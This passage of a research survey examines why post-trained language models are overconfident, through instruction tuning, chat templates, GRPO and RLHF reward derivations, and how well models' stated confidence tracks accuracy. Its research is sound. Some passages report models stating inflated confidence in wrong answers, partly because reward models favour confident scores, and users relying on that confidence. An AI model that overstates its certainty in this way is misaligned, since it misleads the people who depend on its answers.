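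Instruction tuning applies the log loss to every token of a long response, and few of those tokens determine a factual answer. The model also sees a fairly small set of examples several times, so it can lower its loss by memorizing them. Probabilities near 100% are accurate for memorized responses but too high for new questions, so the model becomes overconfident, as image classifiers do when trained for too long. This would explain why Zhu and colleagues saw calibration worsen with each pass through the examples, and why the more varied examples did less harm. The log loss keeps the model calibrated only on text that resembles the training examples, and only until the model begins to memorize them.

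### The effect of the chat format

The overconfidence might also come from the way researchers test post-trained models. Developers train assistants on text in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Assistants often open their turn with a word such as "Certainly", so the probabilities for the first word may have little to do with the answer. Earlier studies nearly always tested base models on plain text and assistants in the chat template, which mixes the effect of training with that of layout.

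Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat template. They gave MMLU questions with four lettered options to the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models. They tested the base version on plain text, and the post-trained version both on the same plain text and in its chat template. Every prompt ended with "Answer:", so the next token should be a letter. The table shows the ECE of the letter probabilities.

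| | Base model | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

All six models became less calibrated after post-training, and the chat template made all six slightly worse. On average, post-training raised ECE by 0.131 and the template added 0.027, so post-training accounts for more than four-fifths of the increase. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with post-training and another 1.1 with the template. In each family, the larger model lost less calibration than the smaller one, perhaps partly because larger models make fewer mistakes, which leaves less room for overconfidence.

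The experiment doesn't settle the dispute over which stage of post-training causes overconfidence, because the models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call "instruction-tuned" had been through all of their developers' post-training.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models how confident they were, to see whether asking directly would give better estimates than the letter probabilities. They used P(True), a percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They asked about each of the four options, including the wrong ones.

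This test also varied who appeared to have given the answer. The answer was either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just written it, or in the user's message, along with the question. The table gives the average ECE for the six models.

| | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Post-trained, plain text | 0.272 | 0.548 | 0.453 |
| Post-trained, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
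| Post-trained, answer in the user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

When asked directly, the post-trained models still had a higher ECE than the base models on all three measures, with or without the template. The template's effect was less consistent here than for letter probabilities, and it improved P(True) for three of the six models.

Moving the answer from the user's turn to the assistant's raised the models' confidence in it by an average of 16 percentage points on P(True), 18 on the percentage scale and 27 on the phrases. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from about 135% to 243%, depending on the measure, when the answer was in the user's turn, and from 198% to 315% when it was in the assistant's.

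Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is good. That would be partly reasonable in an ordinary conversation, where a model does tend to write the answer it gives the highest probability, but it was a mistake here because the researchers, not the model, had put all four letters into the assistant's turn. Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with their users, would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers. The placement may not explain the whole gap, because the prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other).

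The effect also appeared on questions without lettered options. On school maths problems, common misconceptions and open-ended MMLU questions, average confidence was 8 to 20 points higher for answers in the assistant's turn. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern on MMLU, with gaps of 8 points on P(True), 11 on percentages and 22 on phrases.

A user can exploit the effect by pasting a model's answer into a new message and asking the model to assess it. For P(True), this removed about half of the post-trained models' extra ECE relative to their base versions. It doesn't change the model, so it doesn't fix whatever made the letter probabilities overconfident.

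### Training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers shows the pressure towards overconfidence most plainly, because the reward usually depends only on whether the answer is right. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each question and scores each response by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If seven of ten responses are right, each right one scores +0.65 and each wrong one −1.53. Training then makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The scores are zero only when all ten responses are right or all ten are wrong, so the pressure lasts until the model's results stop varying.

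In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO and tested it during training on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the scores differed less from one answer to the next. The part of the ECE due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model was getting more problems right.

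These confidence figures may not be token probabilities, because the probability of a whole written solution would normally be far below 0.88. They may instead apply to the final answer alone or be confidence levels that the model stated.

Yaldiz and colleagues measured the probability of the answer token directly. They trained the same three Qwen3 models with GRPO, this time letting them reason before they answered, and compared the results with those of fine-tuning on the correct labels. The table shows the results for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, on one of the tasks, judging whether a message was safe or unsafe.

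| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.2% | 0.162 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuned on correct labels | 83.7% | 0.035 | 0.78 |
| Trained with GRPO | 87.8% | 0.122 | 0.57 |

GRPO produced the most accurate model, and ECE fell slightly because the model made fewer mistakes. The final ECE of 0.122 equals the model's share of wrong answers, 12.2%, which is again what happens when a model gives nearly 100% confidence to every answer. Users could therefore learn almost nothing from its confidence about which answers were wrong.

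These models were already overconfident before GRPO, and had apparently been through post-training. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question and found that 95% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and task, gave the answer token a probability above 99%. Reinforcement learning makes some of a model's existing responses more common, but these models produced almost no responses with a moderate probability on the answer for GRPO to reinforce.

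To find out why the model gave its answers such high probabilities, researchers took a question that it had answered with a probability close to 100%. They replaced its reasoning with reasoning that it had written for another question and that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and still gave it a probability close to 100%. If the answer token's probability reflected the model's own view of the question, it should have dropped, because the inserted reasoning was about a different question.

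The probability of the answer token measures how clearly the preceding reasoning points to an answer, but it doesn't reflect any doubt about whether that reasoning is correct. The same would be true of any model that reasons its way to a definite conclusion, regardless of its training.

A model's uncertainty can still appear as disagreement between its sampled answers, but reward training tends to remove this variation too. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) describe how training for a single correct answer concentrates a model on its most likely answer and suppresses plausible alternatives. In their programming tests, three separate responses from a model trained this way contained 2.09 different programs on average, compared with 2.98 from a model trained to offer three answers at once. The comparison shows that the same starting model could learn to produce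 more alternatives, but not how many the single-answer training removed.

### How a reward changes the probabilities

A short derivation shows how large the effect can be. Let *q*(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives to a response *y*, let *p*(*y*) be its probability after training, and let *r*(*y*) be its reward. RLHF usually aims for a high average reward but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions multiplied by a constant *β*, so the quantity to maximize is

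$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

A large *β* keeps the model close to where it started, and a small one lets it pursue the reward. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain. The derivative with respect to *p*(*y*) therefore has the same value, *λ*, for every response:

$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} - \beta = \lambda$$

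Solving for *p*(*y*) gives

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With two possible answers, A and B, the constant cancels out of the odds:

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \frac{q(A)}{q(B)}\;e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives A 60% and B 40%, A earns 1 point more than B, and *β* is 0.25. The old odds are 1.5 to 1. The exponential factor is *e*<sup>4</sup>, about 54.6, so the new odds are about 82 to 1 and A's probability is 98.8%.

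On a training question, the right answer gets a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0, so the gap is 1 point. On a new question, the model has no reward to show which answer is right. Suppose training has taught it to treat all questions that start at 60/40 in the same way. If the starting model was calibrated, its preferred answer is right on 60% of these questions and the other answer on 40%, so the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. The gap is then only 0.2, and with *β* at 0.25 the preferred answer's probability rises from 60% to 77%. With a weaker penalty, *β* at 0.05, it again reaches 98.8%, even though that answer is right on only 60% of the questions.

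### When one temperature can undo the change

The formula also shows when a single temperature can repair the probabilities. Suppose a response's reward rises with the logarithm of its old probability, so that *r*(*y*) = *c* log *q*(*y*) for some constant *c*. Then

$$p(y) \propto q(y)^{\,1+c/\beta}$$

Raising every probability to the same power and rescaling is equivalent to changing the temperature. If *c*/*β* is 1.5, the power is 2.5, so 60% becomes 73% and 90% becomes 99.6%. Dividing the new scores by 2.5 restores both original probabilities, and the same constant works for every question.

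A reward need not have this form. In the example with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the reward rises with the old probability itself, not with its logarithm. The next table shows how the probabilities for a few two-option questions change after that kind of training with *β* at 0.25, and then after a correction with a temperature of 2.5.

| Probability before training | After training | After correction |
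|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 62% |
| 70% | 92% | 73% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.98% | 97% |

The correction is slightly off but removes most of the overconfidence. Rewards that roughly follow the starting model's probabilities could therefore explain why Kadavath and colleagues could largely correct their model's overconfidence on several tests by adjusting a single temperature. Their result doesn't prove that such rewards were the cause, since other changes could also have sharpened the probabilities fairly evenly.

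The repair fails when the reward depends on something that the old probabilities did not reflect. For example, suppose the starting model gives A 60% on each of two questions. The reward favours A by 1 point on the first question and B by 1 point on the second, perhaps because people preferred the way B was written. With *β* at 0.25, the trained model gives A 98.8% on the first question and B 97.3% on the second. A temperature of about 10.9 would return A to 60% on the first question but leave B at 58% on the second, where the starting model gave B only 40%.

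Without a penalty, the old probabilities no longer affect what is optimal. A model trained only for correct answers then does best by putting all its probability on correct responses. Ma, Wen and colleagues state that all of it goes to one correct response, which is slightly too strong, because spreading it over several would earn the same reward. If a question has only one right answer, every correct response contains that answer, so its probability is 100% in either case.

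Developers who train on checkable answers now often leave out the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, as Yaldiz and colleagues did in their main experiments. When Yaldiz's team put it back with a *β* of 0.05, Qwen3-1.7B's ECE on commonsense questions fell only from 0.244 to 0.231. The penalty helps little when the model is already overconfident at the start.

### Best guesses and beliefs

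Overconfidence, which the derivation treats as damage, can raise a model's score when training rewards only right answers, because the model does best by always giving the likeliest answer. Suppose the evidence makes one answer 70% likely and the only alternative 30% likely. A model that always gives the likelier answer is right 70% of the time. A model that samples answers in proportion to these probabilities is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of the time.

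More generally, if the model gives the likelier answer with probability *p*, its expected reward is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

The expected reward rises linearly with *p*, from 0.58 at 70% to 0.66 at 90% and 0.70 at 100%, so it is highest when the model never gives the other answer. Log loss, by contrast, is lowest when *p* is 70%. A reward for right answers depends only on the answer the model gives, not on its probability.

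Training on rewards therefore changes a token probability from a base model's forecast of the next piece of text into the chance that the model will take a certain action. A quiz contestant who is 70% sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra should say "Canberra" every time the question comes up, so the contestant's consistency doesn't show certainty. Similarly, a model can do well by putting 99% probability on one answer even when it is less than 99% sure that the answer is correct.

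Always giving the best guess is not the best policy when a task has several right answers or the user needs to know the alternatives. Puri and colleagues give the example of a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who may have appendicitis or a kidney stone. A doctor who considers both might order a blood count and a urine test. A model that has learned always to name the more likely illness would not mention the other, however often it was asked.

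This argument explains sharp probabilities on answers better than the rest of the evidence. P(True) can be seen as another answer, since a model rewarded for correct true-or-false judgments should also commit to the likelier one. But a stated percentage is supposed to report the model's confidence, and a model can give its best guess while stating a low percentage. The inflated percentages that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recorded therefore need a further explanation, such as reward models that favour confident wording.

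### What temperature scaling restores

Temperature scaling can recover useful probabilities from an overconfident model if the model still ranks its answers well, but it cannot correct a poor ranking.

Yaldiz and colleagues used isotonic regression to correct models' confidence on safety judgments after GRPO. This method replaces each score with the accuracy observed at about that level. It can fit far more complicated distortions than a temperature can, but like a temperature, it keeps the scores in order, apart from creating some ties. For Qwen3-1.7B, the correction lowered ECE from 0.122 to 0.048.

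The AUROC before the correction was 0.57, not far above chance, and the correction could do little to raise it because it kept the figures in the same order. The corrected figures were much closer to the model's average accuracy but were still a poor guide to which judgments were wrong. On a second set of safety questions, GRPO lowered the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.56 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.71 to 0.56 for Qwen3-4B.

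GRPO did not always have this effect. On the original safety questions, AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.79 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.72 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B. On the second set, it rose from 0.66 to 0.76 for Qwen3-8B, and isotonic regression lowered that model's ECE from 0.135 to 0.016. In that case, the probabilities still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the correction mainly had to rescale them.

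## How reliable is the confidence a model states?

Post-training often makes token probabilities overconfident, and the strongest commercial models rarely provide them, so most users can only ask a model how sure it is. The model generates its reply as text, and replies to the same question may disagree. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) give the example of a model that answers a question with 100% confidence on one run and gives a different answer with 95% confidence on the next.

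These confidence numbers are still useful if they tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Whether they do depends a great deal on how the researcher asks for them.

### Ways of asking

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) and *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested the main kinds of prompt for asking a model how confident it is.

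| Prompt | What the model does |
|---|---|
| One step | Gives an answer and a confidence level in the same reply |
| Two steps | Gives an answer, then a confidence level in its next reply |
| Fresh chat | Rates a proposed answer in a new conversation |
| Reasoning first | Works through the question before giving an answer and a confidence level |
| Confidence in each step | Rates every step of its working, and the researcher multiplies the ratings |
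| Several guesses | Lists its best guesses, with a probability for each |

Using a fresh chat mimics having someone else check the work, since people often find mistakes more easily in others' work than in their own. It also fits the finding that post-trained models are less confident in an answer when it appears in the user's message. Asking for several guesses makes the model divide 100% among the alternatives. Multiplying the ratings of separate steps penalizes long solutions, since ten steps at 95% each give about 60%.

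Researchers can also ask before the model answers, so that the number refers to its chance of answering correctly.

The model may reply with a phrase such as "highly likely", which researchers must convert to a number before they can score it. Tian and colleagues took the numbers either from a survey of 123 people about what such phrases mean or from the model's record, meaning how often it was right when it used each phrase on a separate set of questions. In the second method, "likely" counted as 60% if 60% of the answers it accompanied were right. For ChatGPT on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the ECE was 0.166 with the survey's numbers and 0.064 with the model's record. The second method corrects the model's scale and needs questions with known answers.

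### The first experiments

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence. They collected its answers to about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems and labelled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on problems of that type. They then trained the model on these labels and tested its stated confidence on new kinds of arithmetic.

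One test used problems with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.374 for the token probability of the answer (lower is better). Token probability can understate confidence on such problems, because a model that knows many suitable primes divides its probability among them. On multiplication and division, token probability did better, scoring 0.104 against 0.155 for stated confidence. The trained model's stated confidence was no better there than giving every answer the same fixed confidence, which scored 0.153. The model also seemed to state only numbers that had appeared in its training examples.

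Tian and colleagues tested whether assistants could state their confidence without special training. They compared the stated confidence with the model's probability for its answer. They estimated that probability from the agreement among ten sampled answers, because token probabilities were unavailable for most of the models. The table shows GPT-4's ECE on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions.

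| | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated confidence, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

ChatGPT and Claude 2 showed similar gains, but Claude 1's stated confidence in a single guess was worse than sampling on SciQ and TruthfulQA, and the results for Llama 2 were mixed. Much of the improvement was in how closely the stated numbers matched actual accuracy, rather than in how well they ranked answers. Tian and colleagues also measured how accuracy rises as a user discards the least confident answers, which depends only on ranking. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 0.950 on TriviaQA with sampling and 0.937 with stated confidence in one guess. Stated confidence ranked answers clearly better than sampling only on TruthfulQA.

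Xiong and colleagues were more pessimistic. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, and found that the stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%. On school maths problems, the models were right far less often than they stated at each confidence level. Better prompts reduced the calibration error, but the models still struggled to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Measuring agreement among sampled answers helped more with this.

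These two results are compatible because a stated confidence can be closer to the truth than the alternative and still be much too high, as GPT-4's error of 0.350 on TruthfulQA shows. Xiong and colleagues found that methods with access to token probabilities did slightly better than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522, but neither is far above chance.

### Why comparisons with token probabilities disagree

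Later studies have continued to disagree about which measure is better. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the result can depend on where the researcher reads the token probability. They tested five open-weight assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, which gives 20 combinations. Each model gave its best guess and a probability in one reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the right-or-wrong label fixed, and computed the answer's token probability in three contexts:

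- after the bare question and the word "Answer:", both in the user's message;
- after the bare question, with "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn;
- after the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability, with "Guess:" at the start of the assistant's turn.

They adjusted the probabilities for length by taking the geometric mean over the answer's tokens. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

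| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, "Answer:" in the assistant's turn | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token probability, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

A researcher who used the bare question would conclude that stated confidence ranks answers better, while one who used the original prompt would usually conclude the opposite. If we count only statistically clear cases, the better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations for AUROC and in 8 for ECE.

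The average ECE of the token probabilities hardly changes between contexts, but the probabilities themselves change a lot. They averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. The average was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt, so which context gave better calibration depended on how hard the questions were. The original prompt gave better calibration in 8 of the 10 combinations where accuracy was above 50%, and in none where it was below 50%.

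Most of the change came from telling the model to reply with only a short guess, which was enough to erase stated confidence's lead in AUROC. Moving "Answer:" from one turn to the other made little difference. The instruction probably matters because assistants tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so the probability that a reply starts with "Canberra" reflects the model's style as well as its knowledge. Asking for a short answer removes much of that effect.

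Other choices mattered less or only in some conditions. Using the first token's probability instead of the geometric mean changed the difference in ECE between the two measures by 0.05 to 0.06. Counting an answer as right only if it matched the reference word for word changed the difference by 0.181 after the bare question but by 0.005 after the original prompt. Scoring the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own changed the difference by 0.224 after the original prompt, but this choice is a mistake because the stated confidence and the label both refer to the model's own answer.

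Kim and Kang found the same shift in models with up to 72 billion parameters, though it was weaker in base models. When the prompt listed lettered options, the measure with the higher AUROC never changed. They conclude that no context is neutral. A system that uses token probability to decide whether to give an answer should measure that probability with the same prompt that produced the answer.

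Stated confidence also varied with details that should not matter. Kim and Kang supplied an answer and had the model write only the probability. Models gave a correct trivia answer 11 percentage points more confidence in its standard form than under another accepted name. They gave correct answers only about 6 points more than plausible wrong ones, and in 22% of pairs they gave the correct answer less. They also gave their own wrong answers about 4 points more than another model's, although they were not told who had written them. Some of this difference may therefore come from a model agreeing with what it would have said anyway.

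### A test in African languages

Stated confidence can be less well calibrated than token probability even on multiple-choice questions, where lettered options avoid much of the problem of context. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested seven open-weight models on exam questions from AfriMMLU, a professional translation of part of MMLU into 16 African languages. In the African languages, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for the probability of the option letter. In English, the two errors were about equal.

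Grimbly used a separate prompt for each measure, and the two prompts led to the same answer on only 73% of the African-language questions. The differing answers don't fully explain the gap between the measures, because stated confidence was also worse for six of the seven models on the questions where both prompts led to the same answer. The gap was small on a second test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

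Neither measure was very useful for finding errors in the African languages. The AUROC was 0.54 for stated confidence and 0.60 for token probability, compared with 0.71 and 0.82 in English. After Grimbly rescaled the stated confidence with a fitted curve, its ECE fell to 0.04, but it still ranked answers barely better than chance.

The models were only about half as accurate in the African languages as in English, and stated confidence tends to fall too little when questions get harder. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of English questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic problems from a law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy ones.

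Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies only difficulty. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

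People show the same pattern, known as the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence is only weakly related to difficulty, because stated confidence then stays near the middle while accuracy rises and falls. A single figure for a model's overconfidence therefore depends as much on the questions as on the model.

### Why so many answers get 95%

Models also state few distinct confidence values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Over the whole dataset, the model stated only eight different values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of the sentences. A user rechecking the least confident fifth of the answers could find that the cutoff falls inside a large group with identical scores.

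*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an extreme case in which the small model Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its trivia answers, although only 57% were right. With so many tied scores, the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations reached 0.805 on the same questions, so the activations contained information about the model's errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

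Token probabilities can recover some of the lost detail. Suppose a model gives "95" a probability of 60%, "85" a probability of 30% and "70" a probability of 10%. It will usually write 95%, but the weighted average is 89.5%. Two answers that would both get a written "95%" can have different weighted averages. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the weighted average ranked answers better than the written number did. This method works only where the developer reveals token probabilities.

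The clustering arises partly because models learn from what people write, and people round too. In LifeEval, 91.4% of the values from ordinary chat models and 61.1% of those from reasoning models were multiples of 5%. Fewer than 1% of the token probabilities that Michael and colleagues examined were multiples of 5%.

Rounding does not explain why the values are so high. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) traced part of the cause to the reward models used in RLHF. They took two copies of each response and added a random confidence score to each copy, from 0 to 3 for one and from 7 to 10 for the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high confidence score, even for responses that people had rejected in favor of another.

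The formula for reward training shows how much such a preference can raise stated confidence. Suppose a model is equally likely to add a high or a low confidence score to its answer, the reward model gives half a point more for the high score, and *β* is 0.25. Training then multiplies the odds of the high score by *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%, whether or not the answer is right. In actual models, the scores stated on commonsense questions were spread out before preference training and bunched near the top afterwards.

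This is strong evidence that reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence numbers, but Leng and colleagues did not test confident wording, such as "definitely" in place of "probably". Preference training also cannot be the only cause of poor calibration, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that base models' stated percentages were already poorly calibrated.

### Results for models in 2026

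ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of them were unknowable without direct access to the facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The rest covered spatial puzzles, exact calculation and the wording of well-known books. The prompt explained the scale, including that 25 means a random guess among four options. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each.

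| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, behind Google's previous generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6's Brier score by getting more answers right. The volunteer had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE).

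Opus 4.6 stated confidence levels across the whole range and was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question. This is limited evidence that overconfidence is fading, because the test makes caution more likely. Its prompt defines the confidence scale, and on many of its questions guesses are easy for a model to detect.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a less favourable result from a September test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% across 123 answers, but 82.9% of them were right. In a version that buried the relevant evidence, it stated less than 90% confidence for only five answers, four of which were wrong, but its average confidence in another 22 wrong answers was about 98%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated a wider spread of confidence values.

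Results on proofs fall between these. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and higher values for the other models. At the highest confidence level, the gap between confidence and accuracy was under 0.01 for GPT-5.2 but 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. A user could therefore rely on GPT-5.2's highest rating much more safely than on Gemini 3.1's, although the two models had the same ECE.

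### Does reasoning first help?

Tian and colleagues concluded in 2023 that asking a model to reason first did not improve the calibration of its stated confidence. ChatGPT's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.110 with reasoning and 0.068 with the one-step prompt. But the reasoning prompt also asked for the confidence in a separate turn. A two-turn prompt without reasoning had an ECE of 0.131, so reasoning may have improved calibration a little while the extra turn made it worse.

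The evidence is clearer for models trained to reason at length. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open-weight reasoning models with ordinary assistants from the same families. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC alike. Greater accuracy doesn't fully explain this. On TriviaQA, an ordinary Qwen2.5 assistant and a reasoning model from the same family were both right about 72% of the time, but the reasoning model had a lower ECE (0.042 against 0.129).

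Yoon and colleagues then found that calibration worsened when they removed the parts of the reasoning in which the model considered other answers or went back on an earlier step. Telling a model to reason explicitly about its confidence helped much less than this exploratory reasoning. Ordinary assistants also became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of it.

Podolak and Verma controlled the amount of reasoning directly. They gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and either stopped its reasoning early or made it continue by adding the word "Wait". The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with a few hundred tokens. Accuracy rose as well, but on questions of simple fact, 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

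A second model given only the first model's written reasoning could largely reproduce its confidence. Podolak and Verma infer that the stated number summarizes the alternatives that came up in the reasoning, and that the model has no hidden estimate to report. Cacioli's result suggests a weaker conclusion, at least for Gemma. A network's activations can contain information about its errors that is not used when it writes a number.

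Other studies found that reasoning increases overconfidence. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for this. If a model settles on an answer at the start and later steps tend to support it, the reasoning looks more convincing as it goes on, but the answer is no more likely to be right. The argument assumes that the model never changes its answer, but reasoning models sometimes do.

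*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that when models answered a question wrongly at every level of reasoning, more reasoning made them more confident in their mistakes. This does not show that reasoning worsens calibration in general, because this selection excludes every case in which more reasoning corrected the answer.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how confident experts were in statements from climate change reports. Its estimates were 6 percentage points too high with no reasoning and 21.3 points too high with up to 384 tokens of reasoning. The study scored these estimates against the experts' confidence in a claim, not against whether the model's own answer was right.

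On tasks with several solutions, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that models that reasoned at length lowered their confidence as the tasks got harder, but models that reasoned briefly stayed confident even as they missed more of the solutions.

Most of this evidence fits the view that reasoning helps when it brings up alternatives and does harm when it only justifies the first answer. That view would also explain why asking for four guesses helped GPT-4 on the harder sets, and it implies that longer reasoning does not help by itself. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. The difference between the last two is smaller than the variation between runs.

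### How people read a model's confidence

Most users see a model's confidence expressed in phrases rather than percentages. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when different phrases introduced it.

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
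| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

People almost never relied on an answer that expressed open doubt, but a mild hedge left most of their reliance in place. They relied on answers with "I would answer it's" as often as on answers with "It is likely it's", even though the first phrase doesn't indicate how likely the answer is to be right. These percentages measure how often people relied on an answer, not how likely they thought it was to be right. Someone who thinks such answers are 70% likely to be right may accept them every time if checking takes too much effort.

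If readers respond this way, they will accept a model's weak answers about as often as its strong ones when it writes "I believe it's" before nearly every answer. Grimbly cites a 2025 study of five widely used languages in which Rathi and colleagues found that models often expressed high certainty in wrong answers and that people relied heavily on those expressions.

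## Do models hold back an answer when an error would be costly?

A mild hedge such as "I believe it's" leaves readers to judge whether to trust an answer. A model can instead abstain when its answer is too likely to be wrong. How much doubt should make it abstain depends on how serious a mistake would be, so researchers tell a model the penalty for a wrong answer and check whether it abstains more often as the penalty rises.

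### The decision threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *L* points. An answer with a probability *p* of being right then earns an average of

$$p - (1-p)L = p(1+L) - L$$

Answering is worthwhile only if this average is at least zero, the score for abstaining. Rearranging gives the decision threshold:

$$p \ge \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The table shows the threshold for several penalties, and what a model would score on average by giving an answer that is 90% likely to be right.

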